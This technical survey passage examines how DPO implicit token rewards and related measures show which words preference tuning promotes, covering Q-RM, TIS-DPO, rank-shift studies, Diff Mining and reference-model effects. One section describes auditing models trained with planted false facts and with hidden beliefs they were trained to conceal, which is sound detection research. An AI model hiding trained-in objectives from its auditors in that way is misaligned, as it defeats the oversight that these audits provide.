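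Part of this pattern is compatible with the theory. A line break can commit an answer to another step of working, and if that makes a correct answer more likely, the line break should score high when the score is read as an advantage. Once the calculation is written out, both models may give the result a probability near 1, so a correct amount can score close to zero even though the answer depends on it. But the score for "$135" doesn't fit the theory, because a token that makes the answer wrong should score low.

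Chen and colleagues also rescaled the rewards to a mean of zero and a variance of one before colouring them. The colours therefore show whether a token scored above or below the average, not whether its original score was positive or negative. A token whose probability didn't change in training can appear above or below the average.

### Do better training results mean better-placed scores?

Chen and colleagues not only visualized the competing rewards but also used them to train a model. Q-RM is a separate network that outputs a number for every token. The reward for an answer is the average of these numbers, and training raises this average for preferred answers and lowers it for rejected ones. Q-RM learns from the same kind of preference pairs as DPO, with no labels on individual tokens. For the mathematical tasks, each pair had one correct and one incorrect answer to the same problem.

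The researchers built every reward model from Llama-3-70B-Instruct and used the rewards to train the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and REINFORCE. They tested the trained models on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of problems. The table shows the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt. After SFT alone, the model solved 63.08 percent of GSM8K and 27.57 percent of MATH.

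| Reward used in training | GSM8K with PPO | MATH with PPO | GSM8K with REINFORCE | MATH with REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number for the whole answer | 66.26 | 27.22 | 67.55 | 29.60 |
| DPO token scores | 68.67 | 27.39 | 68.54 | 26.55 |
| Q-RM | 72.23 | 32.95 | 72.10 | 34.45 |

Averaged over the two tests, Q-RM beats the DPO token scores by 4.6 points with PPO and 5.7 points with REINFORCE. Comparing the DPO token scores with a single score for the whole answer is more useful here, because the token scores should do better if they mark the right places. They lead by 1.3 points with PPO and trail by 1.0 with REINFORCE. On MATH, neither run with DPO scores did better than SFT alone. The small model trained with ordinary DPO solved 68.16 percent of GSM8K and 29.80 percent of MATH, a higher average than either run that used the DPO scores as rewards.

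The small lead with PPO may come from discounting rather than from good placement of the rewards. In the PPO runs, Chen and colleagues discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.9 per token, so a reward given only at the end of a 100-token answer has a weight of about 0.00003 at the first token. This gives an advantage to rewards spread over the whole answer, even if they are spread rather badly. The discount also weakens the theoretical case for the DPO scores, since the values inside a reply cancel exactly only when later rewards count in full.

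The DPO-derived model was better than Q-RM at choosing between whole replies. It scored higher in all four categories of RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model ranks the better of two replies higher. In safety, it ranked 77.8 percent of pairs correctly against Q-RM's 71.4 percent, and in reasoning 84.7 percent against 82.2. Yet Q-RM was the better reward for training. Ranking replies well is therefore no evidence that a model scores individual tokens correctly. This fits the theory, because dividing the same total differently among a reply's tokens doesn't change the ranking.

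Q-RM's success also doesn't prove that its own token rewards are right. Chen and colleagues didn't compare either set of token rewards with labelled tokens. The training algorithms also treated Q-RM differently, using its outputs directly as estimates of the total future reward, so the gain could come partly from that difference.

### Using the scores as weights

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, obtained much larger gains from a related quantity. In ordinary DPO, every token's log ratio counts equally in the loss. They instead give each token a weight according to its estimated reward, so that training concentrates on the good tokens in preferred replies and the bad tokens in rejected ones. The estimate comes from two contrasting models, π⁺, which favours good tokens, and π⁻, which favours bad ones. If they give the token at position t the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, its estimated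 reward r_t and its weight w_t are

$$
r_t = \log p^+ - \log p^-, \qquad w_t = \begin{cases} e^{\,r_t} & \text{in a preferred reply} \\ e^{-r_t} & \text{in a rejected reply} \end{cases}
$$

The researchers clipped r_t to between −0.5 and 1.5, so the weights range from 0.61 to 4.48 in preferred replies and from 0.22 to 1.65 in rejected ones. In the most successful version, π⁺ is trained with DPO, and π⁻ is trained with DPO with the preferred and rejected replies swapped. Both start from the same model, so r_t is the difference between their log ratios to that model, and the starting model's probability cancels. The results therefore don't test the ordinary token score, which still contains the reference model's probability.

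On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of preferences about harmful requests, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained with ordinary DPO gave safe answers 74.4 percent of the time, according to the classifier Llama Guard. Using the estimated weights raised this to 96.7 percent, and GPT-4 rated the new model's replies better than those of ordinary DPO in 79.3 percent of comparisons. Helpfulness hardly changed. The weighted method takes about three times as much computation, but three passes of ordinary DPO reached only 79.8 percent. Training π⁺ with SFT on the preferred replies and π⁻ with SFT on the rejected replies gave 89.6 percent. Using one model with two instructions, to be harmless or to be harmful, gave 75.9 percent, barely better than ordinary DPO.

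Liu and colleagues tested whether the weights themselves mattered by replacing them. With equal weights, 74.9 percent of answers were safe, about the same as with ordinary DPO. With random weights, the share dropped to 21 percent. This drop may overstate how much placement matters, because the control may have been unfair. According to the description, the random weights lay between −0.5 and 1.5, which are the limits for r_t, not for the weights. Some weights would then have been negative, and a negative weight trains the model in the wrong direction on that token. A cleaner control would shuffle the estimated weights among the tokens of each reply. If shuffling lost most of the gain, the positions would have to carry real information.

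Even that result would not show what the information is. The weights are largest where an earlier round of preference training changed the probabilities most, so the second round most strongly reinforces changes the first round began. With data about harmful requests, this could concentrate training on words typical of refusals. Llama Guard would then rate the answers as safer, even if those words were not why labellers preferred one reply to another.

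A test of the cut-off values supports the concern about outliers. When Liu and colleagues allowed r_t to range from −4 to 8, the share of safe answers fell from 96.7 to 91.8 percent, and the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the method fell from 79.3 to 69.4 percent. Extreme log ratios may be poor guides to a token's importance. But these limits also let a single token in a preferred reply have a weight of almost 3,000, which could disturb training even if the estimate were accurate.

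The coloured examples from this work are easier to interpret than the Reddit summaries because the formula determines whether a high weight means a high or low estimated reward. In one example, the user asks how to use hacked customer data for marketing without getting caught. The preferred reply refuses and recommends asking customers for permission, and its safety-related words have the highest weights. In the rejected reply, where a high weight means a low estimated reward, words that promote dangerous content have the highest weights. Further examples concern a pyramid scheme, offshore accounts and access to a neighbour's bank account. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the weights contain some noise and that they are difficult to judge directly because nobody has established the true weight of each token.

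### Checking the scores against marked errors

Labels for single tokens are expensive, but coarser labels would already allow a more direct test. The PRM800K dataset, for example, contains human judgments of individual steps in mathematical solutions. Chen and colleagues used it to train another model to compare with Q-RM. With that model, the small model reached at most 28.2 percent on MATH, compared with 31.6 percent with Q-RM. They didn't use the labels to check whether the DPO scores or Q-RM's rewards fall where people found mistakes.

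One could test this by adding up the token scores within each step and counting how often a step that people marked as wrong has a lower total than a correct step of similar length in the same solution. If the scores carried no information about the mistakes, this would happen about half the time. Repeating the count with the reference model's log-probabilities alone would show whether wrong steps are simply less probable text. If they are, one could find them without a preference-tuned model.

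## Which words does preference training promote?

A coloured reply shows training's effect on only a few words, so to find out which words training promotes in general, researchers compare two models at thousands of positions and count the differences. The counts suggest that turning a pretrained model into an assistant changes its first choice of word at a minority of positions, and that the promoted words are mostly stylistic, such as greetings, connectives, list openers and disclaimers. But because these studies compare a pretrained model with a finished assistant, their counts often combine the effects of SFT and preference tuning. None of the studies below shows which words preference tuning alone promoted.

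### Ranking the assistant's words in the base model

In an early and influential study, *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared base models, which have only been pretrained, with assistants built from them. The assistant answered 1,000 prompts by greedy decoding, always taking its most probable token. At every position in the answers, the researchers gave the base model the same preceding text and checked where it ranked the assistant's token. They called a position unshifted if the base model ranked the token first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if fourth or lower.

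For Llama-2-7b and its chat version, 77.7 percent of positions were unshifted, 14.5 percent were marginal, and the remaining 7.8 percent were shifted. Lin and colleagues report that 5 to 7 percent of positions shifted across three pairs of models, which is slightly lower. The other two pairs were Llama 2 with Vicuna and Mistral with Mistral-Instruct, and similar words shifted in all three.

Some of these words, such as "Thank", "Hello" and the "Of" in "Of course", open a reply politely. "Here" and "including" often introduce a list. "However", "cannot", "sorry" and "apolog" belong to refusals and warnings, and "Rem" is the first piece of "Remember", which starts a closing reminder. Words that carry information mostly appeared at unshifted positions. In an answer about a dog breed, these included "Chihuahua" and the details of the dog's weight and length.

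Lin and colleagues concluded that assistant training mainly teaches a style, while the knowledge comes from pretraining. They tested this with a method called URIAL, which gives a base model a system prompt and three sample answers in an assistant's style, without further training. On their test prompts, base models prompted this way matched or surpassed Mistral-7b-Instruct and Llama-2-70b-chat.

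Ranks are a coarser measure than the token score. If the base model ranks "However" first with a probability of 0.20 and the assistant gives it 0.90, the position counts as unshifted because the top token is the same, but the log ratio is 1.50. A token that rises from fourth place at 0.08 to first place at 0.30 counts as shifted, with a smaller log ratio of 1.32. So an unshifted share of 77.7 percent doesn't mean that 77.7 percent of the tokens would score zero.

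### Why the changes cluster at the start of a reply

The two models differed most in the first few words. Lin and colleagues averaged the KL divergence between the models at each position over the 1,000 answers and found that it fell as the answers went on. The base model's average rank for the assistant's token was below 5 soon after the fifth token, and its probability for that token could come close to 1 by the end.

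Training may still have had a substantial effect on the later text. When the base model predicts the two-hundredth token, its input includes the first 199 tokens of the assistant's answer, and a good predictor continues in the same style. Without those tokens, it might have written something quite different. Lin and colleagues observed that a base model can answer fluently once it is given the opening "Thank you for asking! The".

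The theory of token scores predicts this pattern. "I'm" received all the credit when the reference model was certain to continue with "sorry". Similarly, an early word that commits the model to a style can receive most of the credit, while the words that follow from it score close to zero. Earlier turns of a conversation can have the same effect on later ones.

### Do other assistants promote the same words?

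Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *Nudging*, repeated the analysis with Llama-2-70b, Gemma-2-27b and OLMo-7b, comparing each with its own assistant version. They took 200 prompts each from GSM8K, the general-knowledge test MMLU, and the open-ended instructions that Lin and colleagues used. They kept the same threshold, counting a position as related to alignment if the assistant's most likely token ranked fourth or lower in the base model's predictions.

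These positions were mostly ones where the base model gave no token a high probability. For Llama 2 on GSM8K, Fei and colleagues found that the two models disagreed over 90 percent of the time when the base model's most probable token had a probability below 0.1. That token's probability was below 0.5 at only 11 percent of all positions, but these included more than 80 percent of the positions related to alignment.

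This finding is weaker evidence than it looks, because where a model spreads its probability over many tokens, even a slight change reorders them. Two assistants trained on different samples of the same data would probably also disagree most at such points. But if the shifts were only random reordering, assistants of different sizes wouldn't tend to shift towards the same words. The table shows the percentage of alignment-related positions where Fei and colleagues found the large assistant's first choice among the top three tokens of the smallest assistant in the same family.

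| Prompts | Llama 2 | Gemma 2 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.6 | 87.6 | 38.0 |
| MMLU | 65.4 | 58.2 | 42.7 |
| Open-ended instructions | 69.7 | 59.6 | 46.9 |

The same figure would be zero for the large base model, because the researchers selected positions where the token was outside that model's top three. Agreement of 58 to 88 percent in the Llama and Gemma families therefore suggests that training promoted the same words in models of very different sizes. The evidence is weaker for OLMo, whose small assistant has only one billion parameters and agreed with the larger one at fewer than half of the positions.

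Fei and colleagues also tested whether a few of these words are enough to change the outcome. A large base model wrote the answer, but whenever the probability of its top token fell below a threshold of 0.3 or 0.4, a small assistant supplied the next word. About one token in ten came from the assistant. In one example, the assistant supplied "Sure, I'd" at the start and "So, let's" a little later, and the base model then worked through a sum that it got wrong on its own.

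Averaged over eleven tests, the base model Llama-2-70b scored 33.8, its chat version scored 56.7, and the base model combined with a small assistant scored 57.9. For Gemma 2, the scores were 12.4, 74.4 and 70.3. A small share of the words can therefore account for most of the difference between a base model and an assistant. The experiment doesn't show that style words alone are responsible, because the small assistant also supplied words where the base model's prediction of a fact or number was uncertain.

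### Imitating solutions and rewarding correct answers

Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitation Game*, used the same ranks to compare SFT with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. They trained instruction-tuned models on reasoning problems derived from programming contests. For SFT, they used written solutions. For GRPO, the model wrote eight answers to each problem. Each answer received a reward of 1 if its result was correct and 0 otherwise, and training favoured the answers that scored above the group's average.

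The table shows their results beside those for Llama 2, as percentages of positions.

| Starting model and further training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b base model, full chat training | 77.7 | 14.5 | 7.8 |
| Instruction-tuned model, SFT on reasoning | 78.9 | 15.6 | 5.5 |
| Instruction-tuned model, GRPO on reasoning | 95.1 | 4.8 | 0.2 |

SFT on a collection of reasoning problems shifted nearly as many positions as all of Llama 2's chat training. The texts and models differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the measure responds strongly to any new source of wording. A model that imitates someone else's solutions has to learn their phrasing, whereas a model trained with GRPO learns from its own answers, so training can only reinforce wording it already uses.

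The promoted words also differed. After SFT, they included "requested", "allowed", "sequence", "algorithm" and "grid", many of which are typical of how such problems are phrased. After GRPO, they included "count", "sum", "total", "operation" and "determined". Zhang and colleagues conclude that SFT taught the models a good deal of surface style, while GRPO slightly adjusted how they reason.

The word lists are weak support for the second half of that conclusion. "Count" and "sum" are common in any solution to a mathematical problem, so they could top a list of shifted words without being especially likely to shift. Dividing each word's number of shifts by how often it occurs would help. The SFT models also trained for about 1,500 steps, while the GRPO models trained for 190 steps at a fifth of the learning rate.

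Shifting only a few words doesn't necessarily mean a small effect. Qwen3-8B's average on general reasoning tests rose from 60.2 to 61.7 after SFT and to 63.8 after GRPO. Preference tuning might not also leave 95 percent of positions unshifted, because DPO often resembles SFT in learning from replies that other models wrote, as it did for Tülu 3.

### The word in the reply and the words that could have replaced it

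All the counts so far start from the words an assistant chose, so they can show what training promoted but little of what it suppressed. An ordinary coloured reply has the same limitation, because the tuned model seldom writes a word that training has made rare.

The calculation can easily include the missing words, because each model gives a probability for every word in the vocabulary at each position, and the ordinary method uses only one of them. In the kidney-bean example, the tuned model begins its reply with "No". The table adds invented probabilities for other possible first words, again with β at 0.1.

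| Possible first word | Reference model | Tuned model | Log ratio | Token score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.693 | 0.069 |
| Yes | 0.25 | 0.05 | −1.609 | −0.161 |
| Well | 0.20 | 0.02 | −2.303 | −0.230 |
| It | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Raw | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1.099 | 0.110 |
| All others together | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.511 | −0.051 |

The coloured reply would show only 0.069 for "No". In the full table, the largest change is to "Well", which the tuned model writes once in fifty replies instead of once in five. The probabilities in each column add up to one, so "No" and "Raw" could gain a total of 0.40 only because other words lost 0.40. The whole column also shows that training discouraged both a wrong answer and a hesitant opening.

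This doesn't require running either model again, but it produces a lot of output. A reply of 500 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000 give 64 million scores, most of them for tokens that neither model would ever write there. If a token's probability rises from one in a billion to one in ten million, its log ratio is 4.6, far above anything in the table, but the reply stays the same. A list meant to explain a particular reply should therefore include only tokens that at least one of the models gives a reasonable probability.

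A simpler way to see suppressed words is to score text that the tuned model didn't write. Replies sampled from the reference model contain "Well" at about that model's usual rate, so the word's negative score becomes visible. Rejected replies from the preference data can also be used.

### Counting the most promoted tokens across a corpus

The improbable tokens can be useful when the aim is to discover what a model learned in training. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare a fine-tuned model with the model it came from on ordinary web text, without knowing what the fine-tuning was about. They work with logits, the raw numbers that a model gives to tokens before it converts them into probabilities. With the recommended settings, the method has four steps:

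1. Take 1,000 texts and the first 30 token positions of each, which makes 30,000 positions.
2. At each position, subtract the original model's logit from the fine-tuned model's logit for every token in the vocabulary.
3. Record the 100 tokens with the largest increases.
4. Count how often each token appears in these records, and keep the 100 tokens with the highest counts.

This procedure gives the same list as one based on token scores. Writing π_θ for the fine-tuned model, π_ref for the original one and s for the preceding text, the log ratio for a token v is

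$$
\log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid s)} = \Delta^v(s) - c(s)
$$

where Δ^v(s) is the difference between the logits. The term c(s) comes from the conversion into probabilities and is the same for every token at that position, so it doesn't affect which tokens have the largest increases. It does affect whether a difference is positive. Adding 2 to all of a model's logits makes every difference larger by 2 and changes no probability at all. Kocher and colleagues also describe a variant that counts how often a token's difference is above zero. Anyone who wants to read that as "more probable than before" should use log-probabilities.

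When Kocher and colleagues took the mean or median difference for each token instead of counting, many of the results were noisy or empty. Anyone who averages token scores over many replies to find the words that training promotes may have the same problem.

Most of the test models had learned something specific that the researchers could look for. One series, built on Qwen3-1.7B, had learned false facts about baking cakes. In one of these models, the logit for "cake" was higher than in the original model at 29,862 of the 30,000 positions in random web pages. The researchers also mixed the baking documents with up to twice as much ordinary pretraining text. At every ratio, the method found more relevant tokens than a rival technique that compares the models' internal activations. A GPT-5 agent also guessed the subject of the training better from the method's list of tokens than from the rival's.

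Some of the other models were harder cases. One had learned to prefer cats from training only on sequences of numbers, and its list included "cats", "kitten" and "furry". Another had learned to play a guessing game without ever saying the secret word, "smile". Its list included "selfies" and "photos", though the most frequent entries were combinations with a dash, such as "—you". For a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Okay".

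The most demanding test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct with 52 planted beliefs about what reward models score highly, such as recipes with chocolate. The model was then trained to hide these beliefs. By the researchers' count, the list of promoted tokens contained tokens related to at least a third of the 52. "AI" was among the 100 most promoted tokens at about 60 percent of positions, "Kotlin" at 14.9 percent and "chocolate" at 12.5 percent. In Spanish and other multilingual text, the promoted tokens included colour words, which matched a planted belief about replies in Spanish.

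Kocher and colleagues already knew the model's beliefs when they matched tokens to them. "Kotlin" corresponds to the belief that reward models penalise a certain feature of that programming language, but someone who saw only the word would have a topic to investigate without knowing what the belief was. The list also contains "for", "in" and "to". It looks valuable as a first step in an audit, which is how the researchers recommend using it.

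The standard list covers only the tokens with the largest increases. Recording the 100 largest decreases at each position would produce a matching list of suppressed tokens. That list might include pornographic and vulgar tokens, which often rose when the researchers mixed ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data. The researchers suggest that earlier training may have suppressed these words and that the web text brought them back.

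### Scoring every possible one-word reply

An explicit reward model can also score words that don't come from an existing response. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as a complete answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This took about 128,000 scores for a model based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for one based on Gemma.

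The best answers under one of the Gemma models included "LOVE", "felicity" and "wonder", with scores a little above 4. The worst included "Hitler" and "murderers", at about −9.5, but "pathologist" was almost as low. The reward models also tended to give low scores to words for certain groups of people, including Black people and Jews. Christian and colleagues suspect that this is an unintended effect of training for harmlessness. A word that often occurs in hateful text can get a low score even where it is harmless, and the same could presumably happen to token scores.

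The ten models differed considerably despite being trained for similar purposes. They were also sensitive to how the question was phrased, and they overvalued common tokens. It would therefore be risky to treat the words one preference-tuned model favours as the words people prefer.

In a related analysis, Christian and colleagues ranked possible answers by their log-probability under fine-tuned language models and found mostly common openings such as "The" and "A". Using the log ratio would remove some of this effect, because a word that is equally likely under the reference model scores zero. But the log ratio would still differ from a reward model's score for "The" as a complete answer. At the start of a reply, the log ratio for "The" also reflects everything that could follow it, and a good answer can easily begin with "The".

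One can run the same test on a preference-tuned model by also counting the marker that ends the reply. The reply score for the one-word answer "love" is the score for "love" plus the score for the end marker after it, and one can rank all one-word answers by their reply scores. Few preference pairs contain such short replies, so the ranking would show how the model generalises more than what labellers chose.

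### Isolating the effect of preference tuning

The reward models in this last study learned from preferences, but they don't write replies. The language models in the other studies had other kinds of training, either in addition to preference training or instead of it. Zhang and colleagues measured one stage at a time, but their GRPO stage rewarded correct answers, regardless of people's preferences. Most of the models in *Diff Mining* had learned planted facts, habits or personalities. Fei and colleagues compared base models with fully trained assistants.

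Similar words shifted in all three pairs studied by Lin and colleagues, although the models were trained differently. Llama-2-chat had gone through both SFT and reinforcement learning from human feedback, whereas Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct had gone through SFT only. This suggests, indirectly, that a model can learn to write "However" and "cannot" like an assistant without any preference tuning. But Vicuna was trained on conversations with ChatGPT, which had itself gone through preference tuning, so Vicuna may have copied habits that ChatGPT learned from preferences.

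If SFT already produces most of the familiar assistant phrases, those phrases should have token scores near zero when the SFT model is the reference. Suppose SFT raises the probability of "However" at some position from 2 to 40 percent, and DPO then raises it to 42 percent. The word's log ratio would be large relative to the base model but only about 0.05 relative to the SFT model.

The Tülu 3 checkpoints would allow a direct test because the SFT and DPO models differ only in the preference stage. One could run the counting method on this pair, using chat prompts with replies from both models instead of web pages, and record the largest decreases as well as the largest increases. Running it on the base and SFT models too would show which of the promoted words SFT had already made more likely.

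## How much do the scores change with the reference model and the training run?

A token score measures the difference between two particular checkpoints, so it changes when either checkpoint changes. If the reference model comes from earlier in training, the score also includes the effects of other training stages. Using a different β, a modified loss or more training steps produces a different tuned model, and the most extreme scores seem especially sensitive to such changes.

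### Splitting the log ratio by training stage

Suppose that at some point in a reply a base model gives a word a probability of 0.01, the SFT model gives it 0.20, and the DPO model gives it 0.25. Relative to the base model, the log ratio is log 25, or 3.22. It splits exactly into one part for each stage:

$$
\log\frac{0.25}{0.01} = \log\frac{0.20}{0.01} + \log\frac{0.25}{0.20}, \qquad 3.22 = 3.00 + 0.22
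$$

SFT contributed 3.00 and preference training 0.22. Only the 0.22, multiplied by β, is DPO's implicit reward.

The two parts can have opposite signs. If SFT had raised the probability to 0.40, it would contribute 3.69 and preference training would contribute −0.47. The total would still be 3.22, so the word would look strongly promoted even though preference training made it less likely. This could happen with a stock phrase that the SFT replies overuse and the labellers dislike.

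The implicit reward has to be computed with the reference model from the DPO loss. Training usually starts from that same model, but in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) tuned an SFT version of Mistral 7B with a stronger model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, as the reference. The tuned model scored 20.25 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 16.25 at best when the SFT model was its own reference. For a model trained this way, the ratio to the reference gives the implicit reward, while the ratio to the starting model shows what training changed, and a word can be positive on one measure and negative on the other.

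In another run, the reference was a Llama 3 model with a different tokenizer from the model in training. One can still compute a reply score, but not token scores, because the two models split the text into different tokens.

When the reference model is unavailable, *Reward Auditor* (2025) sets the reference probability to 1, which leaves only the tuned model's probability. In *RM-Bench* (2024), DPO models ranked replies much less accurately without their reference model. But *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) found no consistent drop in accuracy when its models chose the best of several answers without the reference, possibly because the reference, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, was itself good at telling good steps from bad ones.

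Both results concern the ranking of steps or answers. The shortcut fails for colouring words, because the colours would show how predictable each word is instead of how much training changed its probability. In the kidney-bean reply, "tox" had the highest token score, but its log-probability under the tuned model is −0.51, lower than the −0.22 of the comma, which training left unchanged.

### Where zero lies

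It is tempting to treat zero as the border between good and bad words. But the average score depends on which model wrote the text, as two identities show. Both average the score over the possible next tokens a after the text s:

$$
\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta), \qquad
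\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}\right] = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})
$$

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical (Gibbs' inequality). This is why the average in the two-word example was negative over the reference model's choices and positive over the tuned model's. For the first word of the kidney-bean reply, with the rare words treated as a single word, the averages are −0.063 and +0.044.

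If the expected score is only 0.01 per token, a typical 300-token reply by the tuned model has a total score of 3. Mostly positive colouring therefore doesn't show that labellers would have liked the reply.

Strongly negative scores are also rare in these replies. If a token's log ratio is below −3, its probability under the tuned model is less than e⁻³ times its probability under the reference model. The reference probabilities of all such tokens add up to at most one, so their probabilities under the tuned model add up to less than 5 percent. If the reply comes from ordinary sampling, this limit holds at every position, however training changed the model.

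If a third author, such as a person, writes the text with next-word probabilities q, the average score is β[KL(q‖π_ref) − KL(q‖π_θ)]. This average is positive if the tuned model predicts that author's wording better than the reference model does. Setting q equal to either model's probabilities gives the two identities.

### A baseline for each position

For a reply by the tuned model, a fairer zero point is the score one would expect at that position. Subtracting it gives a centred score:

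$$
\text{centred score} = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} - \beta\sum_{v}\pi_\theta(v\mid s)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid s)}
$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and both models already output the probabilities it needs. In the kidney-bean example, the centred score of "No" is 0.069 − 0.044 = 0.025. The scores at this position have a standard deviation of 0.072, so "No" is only about a third of a standard deviation above average. "It", whose probability didn't change, moves from zero to −0.044.

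The baseline should depend on who or what wrote the text. For a reply sampled from the reference model, the expected score at this position is −0.063, and "No" would score 0.132 higher. For text written by a person, q is unknown, so the best available comparison is with other text of the same kind.

Centred scores are useful for colouring words but not for ranking replies. Two replies pass through different positions, so the baselines subtracted from their scores add up to different totals, which can reverse the order of the replies. These baselines don't cancel along a reply as potentials in reward shaping do. A high baseline also marks a position where training changed the model's choices a great deal, and a picture that shows only centred scores hides this.

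### Why preferred replies lose probability

The first identity helps explain an observation that puzzled many DPO users. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues tracked the average reply scores on the Reddit summaries during DPO. When SFT came before DPO, the averages for preferred and rejected summaries both fell, while the gap between them grew. Without SFT, the averages showed little trend, and the average for preferred summaries stayed above zero.

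They attribute this to developers often running SFT on the preferred replies from the same dataset. The preferred replies then resemble samples from the reference model, and the average score of such samples must become negative once the model changes. The argument is exact only if the SFT model perfectly reproduces the distribution of preferred replies. Otherwise, the tuned model could still come to predict those replies better. The explanation also applies less directly to Tülu 3, whose developers took the replies in the preference pairs from a pool of models.

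*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) gives another reason, which doesn't depend on the SFT data. It analyses pairs of one-token replies and the output vectors that a model uses to compute each token's logit. When the preferred and rejected tokens have similar vectors, lowering the rejected token's probability also lowers the preferred token's. Probability rises most for tokens whose vectors point in the direction of the difference between those two vectors. A word in neither reply can therefore get a high score, as may have happened to the wrong token in the SQL query.

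Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, describe DPO's implicit rewards as over-optimised, meaning that training widens the gap between replies in ways that limit or harm the quality of what the model writes. They point out that the term β log Z(x) cancels from the DPO loss, and nothing else in the loss keeps the combined probability of the two replies steady. In their example, replies A, B and C start with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and B is preferred to A in the only training pair. If A and B both lose probability, C gains it, even though C was never compared with another reply.

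Their remedy is to add a penalty to the loss:

$$
\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)^{2}
$$

The bar stands for a length-normalised probability, the geometric mean of a reply's token probabilities, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The new loss, N-DPO, raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 21.7 with ordinary DPO to 25.0. Part of this gain may come from length normalisation, which N-DPO also applies to the DPO loss. When the versions with and without the penalty both used length normalisation, the penalty added 0.7 to 1.9 points across three models.

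So a negative total for a preferred reply is normal after DPO and doesn't mean that the model learned the preference backwards.

### Rare tokens and extreme scores

The fall in probability is concentrated in a few tokens. For the Llama model tuned with DPO, Im and colleagues found that most tokens had log ratios between −2.5 and 2.5, while the lowest value in a reply was typically around −10. With N-DPO, the overall distribution hardly changed, but the lowest values changed a lot. Their figures for two other models, computed on the same tokens for both losses, show how much the extremes depend on how the model is trained.

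| Model and loss | Mean log ratio | Standard deviation | Lowest log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, DPO | −0.30 | 1.06 | −22.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, N-DPO | −0.48 | 1.57 | −40.3 |
| OLMo-7B-SFT, DPO | −0.16 | 1.38 | −57.4 |
| OLMo-7B-SFT, N-DPO | −0.38 | 1.35 | −27.9 |

The penalty was meant to make the outliers less extreme, but Mistral's lowest value was even lower with it. The N-DPO runs also used three times the learning rate and a different β, so the differences in either direction can't be attributed to the penalty alone.

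With ordinary DPO, 4.9 percent of Mistral's tokens and 1.8 percent of OLMo's had log ratios below −2. In each model, these tokens accounted for about two thirds of the net total over all tokens, so a reply's score can depend mostly on a few words.

Many of the outliers are full stops, line breaks and words such as "the" and "and". These are among the most common tokens in any text, so the counts don't show that they are especially likely to become outliers. The end marker occurs only once in a reply, yet it was an outlier 37 times among OLMo's 55,261 tokens. That would be about one reply in six if the replies averaged 250 tokens.

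Because the score depends on a ratio, improbable tokens can easily get extreme scores. A rise in probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 gets the same score as a rise from 0.1 to 1, though the first changes the model's choice in about one sample out of 1,100 and the second in nine out of ten. A log ratio of −57 means the probability fell by a factor of roughly 10²⁵, far more than is needed to keep a token out of the model's replies.

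Training also changes the log-probabilities of improbable tokens more easily. If a token has probability p, a small increase in its logit raises its log-probability by 1 − p times that increase. This factor is 0.01 for a token at 99 percent and almost 1 for a token at 0.01 percent. A token's log-probability therefore stops rising as the token approaches certainty, but it can keep falling as the token becomes less probable. Im and colleagues describe the training signal as inversely proportional to the token's probability, which overstates the imbalance, because the change in probability that a given step produces also shrinks as p does.

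A display can reduce this problem by capping the colours at a fixed log ratio and printing both probabilities next to any token beyond the cap. The reader can then see whether a strong colour comes from a common word becoming rare or a rare word becoming slightly rarer.

### Changing β

β affects the score as a multiplier and also through the model that training produces. One might hope that the two effects cancel, since a model trained with a β half as large should have log ratios about twice as large. For the difference between two replies, they do cancel in theory. For single tokens they don't, because the value of the text so far depends on β as well. The table repeats the "I'm sorry" example with a perfectly trained model and the same reward of 2 on "sorry".

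| β | I'm | The | sorry | sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.51 | −0.54 | +0.95 | −1.05 |
| 1 | +0.48 | −0.95 | +0.57 | −1.43 |
| 0.1 | +0.07 | −1.86 | +0.07 | −1.93 |

At every β, "I'm sorry" scores exactly 2 more than either of the other replies, but the scores of the individual words change with β. With β at 0.1, the two good words are almost colourless, and nearly all the colour is on the words to avoid. Each good word starts at a probability of 0.5, which can at most double, so neither can score above 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.07. With β at 10, "sorry" scores almost twice as much as "I'm". Pictures from models trained with different β can therefore differ even when the preferences and the quality of training are the same.

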